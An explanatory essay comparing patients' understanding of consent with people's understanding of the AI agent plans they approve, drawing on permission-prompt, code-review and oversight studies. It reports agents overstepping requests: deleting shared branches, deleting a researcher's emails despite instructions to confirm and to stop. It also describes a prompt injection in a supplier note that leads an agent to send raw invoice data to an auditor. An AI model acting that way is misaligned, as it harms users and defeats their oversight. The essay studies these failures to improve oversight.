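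The two established drugs are the harder case because Elena's mistake harms her so little. Ethicists disagree about whether researchers have to mention randomisation in such trials. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of the debate about trials run under everyday conditions, reports David Wendler's view that randomisation adds no risk when the evidence doesn't favour either treatment, so researchers don't need to disclose it to protect people. Others reply that randomisation removes the doctor's judgement about the individual patient, which is itself a protection. If one drug tends to cause weight gain and Elena has diabetes, a doctor might take that into account, but a computer assigning drugs at random would not unless the trial's rules excluded people like her.

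Some participants care about randomisation regardless of the risk. In *What do parents think of using informational videos to support recruitment*, several mothers who had joined parenting trials said they hadn't known that chance decided whether they got the new programme or the usual care. One was unsure whether she would have agreed if she had understood. This is a reason to explain randomisation even in a safe trial, because researchers can't tell in advance who will mind.

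### What consent is for

The disagreement arises partly because consent serves several functions, and a misunderstanding can undermine one without affecting the others. Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* discusses a proposal to analyse consent by its functions, but argues that the basic meaning of informed consent is still autonomous authorisation. Treating consent only as authorisation, however, makes it harder to see what Elena has lost and kept.

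The first purpose of consent is to respect a person's choice. Elena still controls whether she takes part, because she knows she can refuse or leave. She has less control over what she takes part in, because she agreed to a trial in which her doctor would pick her tablet, and this trial doesn't work that way. One way to judge the harm is to ask whether she would have joined had she known. If so, her mistake changed little, but if not, the researchers are using her in a way she would have refused. Some people probably would not have joined, since people who understood the invented trials described earlier were less willing to enrol a relative.

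Consent also protects people from harm, but that can't be its only purpose, because doctors need it even for treatment that would certainly help. An ethics committee can protect Elena from an unreasonably dangerous trial even if she doesn't understand randomisation, but it can't decide for her whether possibly taking a placebo for six months is acceptable, given her job or her family. Her mistake may also make her right to withdraw less useful. Someone who knows she may be on placebo might leave after two bad months, while Elena might stay because she trusts that her doctor picked the right tablet.

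Responsibility is harder to assign when understanding is partial. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorises something shares responsibility for the consequences, provided the professional isn't negligent. It is fair to say that Elena accepted the risk of drowsiness, because she understood it. It is much less fair to say that she accepted the risk of six months of untreated migraines on placebo, because she thought her doctor had ruled that out.

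The law mostly assigns responsibility based on what the doctor said. Hall (2024), one of the lawyers drafting the American Law Institute's first summary of medical malpractice law, writes that the first of its two sections on informed consent covers the standards for adequate disclosure. Focusing on disclosure is practical because a court can examine a form more easily than a patient's past beliefs. But it means a clinic can be free of legal blame for an outcome the patient never knowingly accepted.

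Elena may still be partly responsible for her misunderstanding. If the researcher told her plainly that a computer would choose her tablet and asked her to explain it back, and she ignored him, she had a fair chance to avoid the mistake. If he handed her 21 pages of difficult prose and asked whether everything was clear, he is mostly responsible.

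## How well do people understand the AI plans they approve?

Researchers have measured how often people approve AI agents' proposals, and sometimes how often people stop harmful ones. But researchers have almost never asked approvers what they thought they were approving. There is therefore much less evidence on their understanding than on patients' understanding, and most of it concerns people who write software.

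### One approval, step by step

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual setting, it asks for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same program, and developers usually keep some branches on their own computers and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and tried to delete every match. The request didn't say where the old branches were, and the user may have meant only the ones on his own computer.

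Suppose a developer in manual mode gets this request. She sees a delete command containing the pattern, and she can approve or refuse it. She can't tell from the command which branches match, whether a colleague has unfinished work on one of them, or whether anyone could restore them. She also has to notice that the agent decided for itself that "old branches" included the shared ones. If she approves, the command deletes all the matches at once. If she also chooses "don't ask again", the agent can run later commands of that kind without a prompt. Some users allow every Python program, which amounts to a general permission because a Python program can do almost anything a typed command can.

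Other requests look harmless even to someone who checks every word. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. Even if she understands the request perfectly, she can't spot the problem unless she knows what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

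Many people now see fewer of these prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Most of the published figures on how people handle the prompts appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which gives the company's reasons for the change, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

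### An older test on phones

Approval screens had similar problems long before AI agents. In 2012 Felt, Ha and colleagues published *Android Permissions*, a survey of 308 phone users and a laboratory study. Before installing an app, users could look at the permissions it requested, such as access to their contacts, and cancel if they objected. Installing the app counted as approving them. According to slides by Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, 17.5% of people in the survey claimed to look at the permissions. In the laboratory, 17% looked at them while installing an app, and 42% did not know that they existed.

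Phone users made one decision per app, about a fixed list of permissions, while a developer supervising an agent may have to make dozens a day, about commands the agent chooses as it works.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic initially reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Users were much more critical of whole plans, rejecting 39% of them.

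An approval rate doesn't measure how well people understand what they approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. Ana reads every request and refuses exactly those 30. Ben reads none and refuses 30 at random, so on average he stops about one harmful request. Both have approved 97%. To tell whether real users are more like Ana or Ben, we would need to know how many requests were harmful and which ones the users refused. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it suspects that many users click by reflex.

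The higher rejection rate for plans is hard to interpret too. People may read plans more carefully, but plans also contain more to disagree with, and rejecting one is an easy way to ask for changes.

The 97% also leaves out everything people have allowed in advance. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned the permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

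### Do approvers stop a dangerous request?

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably made them less careful. However, people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

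These figures may make approvers look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a disaster wouldn't have affected them. Some may have understood the command and approved it anyway because it was only a test, but nobody asked them what the command would do.

Ordinary users did poorly at supervising an AI assistant through a simulated day. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants oversaw 18 actions as the assistant sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. One group allowed or denied each action. Another let the assistant do whatever it judged to fit the request and answered questions about the rest. A third set standing rules beforehand. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), the standing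 rules blocked less overreach than the other two methods, partly because people had set most of their rules to "ask". In most cases where the assistant overstepped, a person had explicitly approved the action.

Supervision sometimes helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant did eight website tasks alone and supervised the agent Operator on eight others. Participants watched a video of the agent working, and letting the video play on counted as approval. According to Hossain and colleagues, the study found that supervision helped avoid manipulative website designs but narrowed participants' attention and took mental effort.

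### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans, some could step in while the assistant was working, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct result.

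The researchers counted a judgement as right if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the judgements were right, which is the score someone would get by trusting every plan. The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans came close to doing that. The table gives the approximate share who trusted each plan, worked out from the published scores, and how often the assistant got the task right when nobody could step in.

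| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Task done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Sound | 96% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Sound | 85% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones, about 87% of the time. The currency plan was flawed because it put both exchanges into a single step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it carried out one exchange and skipped the other. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, but most didn't apply it to the plan. Similarly, patients can know the facts on a consent form but miss what follows from them.

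The table also shows that a plan's quality doesn't always determine its result. The credit card plan had a flaw but usually worked, so many people who trusted it got the result they expected. The trip plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. An approver therefore has to judge both the plan and how the agent will carry it out.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but worsened the three sound plans, whose averages fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. People with more experience with language models trusted the assistant more but were no better at judging its plans.

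Current agents probably make fewer crude mistakes than an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so we can't assume that approvers now do better or worse.

Wrong answers can be convincing partly because developers often train language models to give answers that people rate highly, and people can rate an answer highly because it looks right even when it is wrong. In 2024 Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training made raters accept more wrong answers.

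More recent work suggests people don't reliably do better when they can see more of what an agent did. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a new display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also raised their false confidence. They also cite a study by Li and colleagues, in which people rarely noticed when someone used a compromised agent to deceive them.

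### Reviewing code that AI has written

Software teams also approve finished work. A developer who wants to change the shared code submits a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI.

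By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
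| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% |

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Approving without comment is like a patient nodding and asking no questions. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have barely looked, and nobody tested which.

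The lighter review didn't obviously reduce quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and follow-up fixes showed no sign of trouble. This is some evidence that silent approvals were good enough, but these measures miss many defects and don't show whether anyone at the company understands the new code well enough to change it later.

Volume probably explains more of the decline than blind trust in AI. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. People were just as likely to review the AI-written ones and wrote about 9% more comments on them. The company had bought AI tools without usage limits and pushed people to use them, so other companies may have seen smaller changes.

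### Has anyone tested approvers the way researchers test patients?

Approvers often say they understand. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behave, and only 0.9% said they didn't understand at all. But 62.6% doubted that agents always do what they claim to be doing, so at least 35.6% gave both answers.

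The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. Having to explain an agent's behaviour aloud may have made them notice gaps they would miss when answering a tick-box question. One had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

Of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. The study didn't test whether the careful readers understood the requests.

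The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing approvers the way patients are tested. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. They scored both comprehension and decisions.

| What the screen showed | Comprehension score | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
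|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People who saw more information understood more and approved fewer harmful requests. The low score for the short description therefore reflects poor disclosure as well as poor comprehension. The same may be true of the Nigerian surgical patients' results, since their surgeons may never have mentioned the risks. Real users might do somewhat better with a short description because they would remember the instructions they had given.

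But disclosure wasn't the whole problem, because the volunteers who saw the full log had all the facts and still approved about a third of the harmful requests. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance.

The comprehension scores are hard to compare with patients' scores because Hossain and colleagues don't report the questions. After correcting for guessing, a score of 57.1% would mean that about 14% knew the answer if each question had two options, and about 43% if it had four. The volunteers also judged invented tasks in which half of the requests were harmful, which may have made them more suspicious than someone who sees a harmful request once a month.

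Another study, which Salerno and colleagues cite, tested understanding of the finished work. Balepur and colleagues found that students using coding agents did better on their first tasks but understood the code less well. No published study appears to have asked people who had just approved an agent's plan in their own work to explain what it would do, what it could damage, and whether they could undo it.

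## What do the medical findings imply for approving AI plans?

If only about half of trial participants know that chance decides their treatment, people who approve AI plans may not understand much either. The argument has four steps:

1. Many patients miss central facts about a single decision, even after a doctor has explained it.
2. AI plans can be longer and stranger than an operation, and approvers face far more of them.
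3. Approvers therefore understand less of what they approve than patients do.
4. An approval therefore gives less assurance than a patient's consent that the result will be acceptable.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, starting from measurements of patients' understanding, but several writers come close. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) applies the medical idea of informed consent to people who let companies train AI on their writing or photographs. It argues that even the most detailed disclosure may not be enough, because AI models are too complex for most people to understand and even their designers can't predict exactly what they will produce. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) makes a similar argument about robots that interact with people. It argues that giving someone information isn't enough for informed consent if they can't take it in.

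Hossain and colleagues argue that approving an agent's actions has all the known weaknesses of permission screens and consent pop-ups, and a new one, because the fact an approver needs may be in an earlier step. *Consent All the Way Down*, from Stanford's law school, criticises a proposal for deciding when hospitals should tell patients about AI tools. The proposal relies on staff to catch the AI's errors, but also lists reasons why staff often miss them.

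### Do the steps hold?

The claim about patients is well supported, but patients understand some things better than others. In a New Delhi study, 94% of surgical patients knew their diagnosis, while 56% could fully recall the complications. People approving AI plans are probably in a similar position. A developer knows what she asked the agent to do but is less likely to know what else its plan will change.

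The claim about AI plans is only partly right. Many of an agent's requests fit on one line, while the long consent form in Emanuel and colleagues' trial had 7,080 words. A developer also usually knows her own software better than a patient knows the arteries in her neck. But a short request can lead to a lot of activity. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one broad task can set off a cascade of smaller actions involving other services and agents, so a person can end up dealing with parties she never meant to authorise. The clearest difference is that a patient agrees to an operation once, while a developer may approve dozens of requests in a day.

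Approvers may understand more than patients do, because they have some advantages that patients lack. Their approval can still be poor protection, because the approver may be the only person who looks at an AI plan before the agent carries it out. By the time a patient is asked to decide, regulators, ethics committees and the surgeon's training have usually ruled out the worst options.

### What approvers have that patients lack

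Unlike most patients, many approvers are trained in the work they are approving, and they are not ill or waiting for surgery. They can reopen the plan, run tests, ask the agent as many questions as they like, and undo some of its actions.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers most of these advantages. Each programmer had a coding agent write six short Python functions, and could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

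The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded result (39%). Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough, but skill probably helps a lot. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Even the advanced programmers left about 43% of the silent defects in the code. The researchers counted only defects that people fixed, so some programmers may have noticed a problem and failed to repair it. They may also have taken less care than they would at work, because nobody was going to use the code. Still, the result shows that training and the chance to test don't guarantee that someone will find a problem.

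Patients can also reread the form and ask questions, but they rarely ask about something they wrongly believe they understand. The programmers were similarly overconfident, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

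Being healthy may improve understanding less than one would expect. The volunteers in Emanuel and colleagues' trial had no treatment to worry about, yet those who read the long form averaged only 66% for comprehension. In the Boston survey, sicker patients knew about as much as the others, though few very ill people replied.

The ability to undo an action is a bigger advantage. A developer who has a backup can restore a deleted file in minutes, so she doesn't need to understand the deletion as well as a patient should understand an operation. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners care about whether they can reverse an agent's action and work out afterwards what happened, as well as whether the agent has permission. But payments and sent emails are harder to undo than file deletions.

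### What makes approval harder

Approvers may stop reading carefully when they have many requests to check, as Anthropic's testers may have done late in their sessions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what an approver must keep in mind for every decision: the agent's goal, what it has already done, the steps still to come, and what could go wrong. The paper argues that current interfaces don't support approvers in doing this.

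Careful checking also takes time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short description of the action and 38.6 seconds with a full log. At those rates, 100 requests a day would take about 27 minutes with the description and 64 minutes with the log. An approver under pressure would probably prefer the short description, even though volunteers who used it approved more than half of the harmful requests.

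A new plan may also have no past cases from which to estimate its risks. A surgeon can say that 2 in 100 patients have a stroke during an operation because surgeons have done it many times. An engineer whose agent proposes an unusual way to combine two databases may understand every step and still not know how likely it is to lose data, and the agent's developers may not know either. The risks of routine actions are easier to estimate than those of surgery, since a company can count how many of its last 10,000 automated restarts caused trouble. But a new version of the agent may behave differently, and the count doesn't help with unusual plans.

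An approver's decision often puts other people at risk. Elena, who misunderstood randomisation in the migraine trial, risked her own treatment. If an engineer misunderstands a plan, customers who had no chance to ask questions may lose their records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* asks whose consent should count when an agent's actions affect bystanders. A patient's consent can make an operation permissible because the body is hers, but an engineer can't give up her customers' rights for them. The engineer's approval is therefore mainly a safeguard, and if she lets something harmful through, it matters little that she chose freely.

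### Explanations from the system that wants approval

The agent that proposes an action often also writes the explanation of what it will do. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since surgeons explain the operations they recommend, and some cardiologists overstated the benefits of stents. An AI system can produce far more explanation than a doctor, far faster, and people find its explanations persuasive.

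In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped to choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters trained against the AI, they still shifted opinions by about 4 points less. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

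AI seems to have an advantage because it supplies more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People felt they had learned as much from the false claims, and could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A long explanation could therefore leave an approver feeling well informed about a plan she has misunderstood.

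However, the AI systems in these experiments were told to persuade people, while an agent explaining its plan usually is not. The participants also had no stake in the policy and no quick way to test a claim, whereas a developer can run the code. AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that does little to help an approver, who decides within minutes. The experiments show that AI explanations can mislead people, but not how often agents' explanations do.

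### What carries over from medicine

Several kinds of failure occur in both patients and people overseeing AI.

| Kind of failure | Patients and trial participants | People overseeing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed without being so | 78% of women in the Japanese screening trial felt they understood the risks, but 14% were right about the extra risk | Programmers were highly confident about 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix |
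| Knowing a fact but not what follows from it | 87% of American arthritis patients knew some people would get a placebo, but only 50% thought they might | People who had learned that an assistant takes one action per step still trusted a plan that put two in one step |
| Agreeing without reading | 18% of participants in a Canadian study had not read the whole information letter | 20.6% of software practitioners who answered a survey question approved requests by default |
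| Failing to notice that someone else has misunderstood | Leipzig anaesthetists thought that 94% of the patients who made a mistake had understood | No direct test |

These parallels make it reasonable to expect the same failures in approvers, and to test approvers' understanding instead of asking whether they understood.

We can't use the medical percentages to estimate how well people understand the AI plans they approve. The results for surgical patients in Enugu and New Delhi differed widely, partly because of how and when the researchers asked. If a result from one hospital can't predict the result in another, it can't predict how well a software team understands its agent. The percentages also measure different things. The 52% is the share of trial participants who understood randomisation, while the 57% is the average comprehension score of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers on unrelated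 questions.

### A thousand plans

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 plans and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer understands some of the harmful plans, and she refuses 90% of the ones she understands. She approves everything she doesn't understand, because nothing looks wrong. If *u* is the share of the harmful plans that she understands, the number she lets through is

10 × (1 − 0.9 × *u*).

The table assumes that she never refuses a harmless plan.

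| Harmful plans she understands | Harmful plans she approves | Chance that an approved plan is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| A fifth | 8.2 | About 1 in 120 |
| Half | 5.5 | About 1 in 180 |
| Four-fifths | 2.8 | About 1 in 350 |
| All | 1 | About 1 in 990 |

If she understands half of the harmful plans, requiring her approval makes an accident somewhat less likely, but more than half of those plans still go ahead. These invented numbers only illustrate how understanding limits what approval can do.

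Only her understanding of the harmful plans matters here. If she understood 800 of the harmless plans and only 2 of the harmful ones, she would score about 80% on a test covering all the plans, but she would let 8.2 harmful ones through. Harmful plans may well be harder to understand than harmless ones, because complicated plans go wrong more often and because an attacker who plants instructions in a document wants the resulting plan to look ordinary. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of programmers who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

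The reviewer could instead refuse every plan she doesn't understand. If she understands half of the harmless plans and half of the harmful ones, only 0.5 harmful plans would get through, but she would also refuse 495 harmless ones. That would make the agent nearly useless for routine work. Refusing might be sensible for a few plans a week that could do serious damage.

The 90% may also be too high, because people sometimes approve an unwanted action even when the screen describes it plainly. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* included seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. When participants had to decide on every action, they approved those seven 40% of the time. For example, 12 of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some may have seen no harm in it, and nobody lost a real file.

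### Remedies

| Remedy | Tested in medicine? | Tested with AI agents? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary of moderate length | Yes | Yes, in one small study | An error in the summary misleads everyone who relies on it |
| Comprehension check before approval | Yes | No | Time at every approval |
| Approving goals and limits instead of steps | No | Yes, with poor results | Broad rules stop useful actions or allow harmful ones |
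| Independent review | Long in use, but not tested in the consent trials | Yes, for automated reviewers | Delay and false alarms |
| Easy withdrawal | An established right, but not tested as a remedy | No | Backups, waiting time and half-finished work |

### Summaries and comprehension checks

In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, people learned more from the medium-length form than from the 21-page or three-page one. People approving AI plans probably also need something between a one-line description and a complete log.

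Hossain and colleagues tested such a summary on one of their four screens. For the invoice task, it quoted the user's original limit and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would next send it to the auditor. Volunteers with this screen approved fewer harmful requests than those who had the same facts in a log. After adjustment, the difference was about 8 fewer approvals per 100 harmful requests, but it could plausibly be anything from 20 fewer to 4 more. Volunteers also decided about 5 seconds faster with the summary.

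The summary did not help with the hardest cases, where the violation depended on a link across several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

The agent should not write this summary itself. In the researchers' design, a separate program records what the agent does and traces which files came from which. That program caught 89% of 120 violations in a test. If it misses one, the screen won't warn the approver, and a tidy summary may make her less likely to look further. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) recommends an overview of outcomes that stays on the screen and updates as the agent works. The new display tested in that paper helped people find errors faster but also made them falsely confident. Its highlights were prepared by hand, and the paper cautions that a working version might highlight the wrong things.

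With a comprehension check, the approver would have to answer questions about the plan before she could approve it. The engineer freeing up space on a server might have to say which files the plan would delete, whether anyone has another copy, and how long customers would be cut off. Quizzes and teach-back have improved patients' understanding in several trials. Hossain and colleagues measured comprehension but didn't make people answer correctly before deciding, so the effect of that requirement on approvals is unknown.

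At one minute each, 100 checks take an hour and 40 minutes, so a company could reasonably limit them to actions that are hard to reverse or that affect outsiders. Approvers might also learn to give the expected answers or paste the questions into a chatbot. If the agent wrote the questions, it could make them easy. *Consent across power differentials* describes the general problem that a party with a lot of control over another can manipulate any sign that it is respecting the other's wishes, even without meaning to.

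It may help to ask what an approver checked instead of how sure she is. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were about equally confident whether or not they had fixed the silent defect, but they rated their own checking at 4.14 out of 5 when they had fixed it and 3.49 when they hadn't. This is a weak signal, and it would probably disappear if a company rejected approvals with low ratings, because people would give higher ones.

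A company could also plant harmful requests that never run, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, to measure how many its approvers catch. Learning that they missed one may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

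### Approving goals and limits

A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't approve each incision. Similarly, an approver could agree on a goal and some limits, such as "free up space, but delete nothing from the last month", and leave the steps to the agent. She would have fewer decisions to make and could think longer about each one.

Yan's study shows how this can fail. Thirty-five participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than asking for approval of every action did, mostly because participants said yes when the assistant asked. They felt as much in control as the other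 participants.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks cautious. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and no useful ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known this outcome in advance, and a strict rule might have blocked something they wanted. Narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one colleague but asking about new recipients, might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests them but did not test them.

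Software also has to work out which rule applies to an action. When Yan simulated "never" rules, using a language model to sort the agent's tools, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and unnecessarily stopped 4% of the rest. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%.

Telling an agent its limits in words isn't enough. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes telling AI with broad human-level abilities to check before doing anything consequential. The system would then have to judge what is consequential, and it may get that wrong. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests building fixed barriers into the software around the most sensitive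 actions and giving the agent more freedom elsewhere.

### Independent review

Some philosophers accept consent from patients who only partly understand a trial, in part because an ethics committee has already reviewed it. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that patients' consent can't make up for medical AI that fails to meet proper standards of safety and fairness. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't use a developer's approval to excuse an unsafe agent.

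*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes requiring agents to obtain evidence from an independent, authoritative source before taking a consequential action. For example, before paying a supplier, an agent might need the purchasing department to confirm that the goods had arrived. The proposal comes with a demonstration program but no evidence that it prevents harm. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (2026) recommends tools for ethics oversight and explicit conditions under which a person can override the agent, but these are also only proposals.

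Researchers have tested automated reviewers more thoroughly. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the company inserted. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring program block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent did something harmful fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agents completed slightly less useful work. Both teams were testing reviewers they had built themselves.

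A reviewer that can only raise concerns is much weaker than one that can refuse. In another part of Yan's study, a language model flagged 10 of the assistant's 18 actions for the user to decide, including all seven that went beyond the request. Users then approved those seven 46% of the time. A hospital's ethics committee, however, can refuse a trial even if patients would have agreed to it. A company would have to decide which actions its reviewer may refuse, and people will resent a reviewer that often blocks useful work.

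The reviewer also has to make different mistakes from the approver. In the example of 1,000 plans, a reviewer as good as the approver would cut the number of harmful plans that get through from 5.5 to about 3.0 if their mistakes were independent. If the same plans confused both of them, the reviewer would catch almost nothing more. This is a reason for caution when the reviewer and the agent use the same language model.

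Review can also be slow, and it can make explanations worse, as the American ethics boards' standard passages do. But a committee usually reviews a trial once for hundreds of participants. A company could likewise review a type of task once, set firm limits for it, and leave individual approvers to decide only on unusual requests.

### Stopping and undoing

A trial participant's right to leave does little to protect her if she believes she can't use it, as most of the women in the South African HIV trial believed. The equivalent for someone using an AI agent is a control that stops the agent whatever it is doing. The control has to work from outside the agent, because the agent that deleted the researcher's emails carried on after she told it to stop.

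For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo the action. This would replace many approvals with a delay of a few seconds, but nobody in the study used this design. People might ignore countdowns as readily as they click through prompts, and the company would have to keep copies of whatever the agent changes.

Undoing an action also helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. Suppose people could undo 60% of the 5.5 harmful plans the reviewer approved, and noticed the harm in time for half of those. That would prevent lasting harm from about 1.7 plans, and the other 3.8 would still cause it.

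Stopping a plan halfway can be worse than finishing it. An agent that stops while moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one. Before approving such a plan, a person needs to know when it can no longer be safely stopped, just as a patient should know that a surgeon can't always stop an operation once it has begun.
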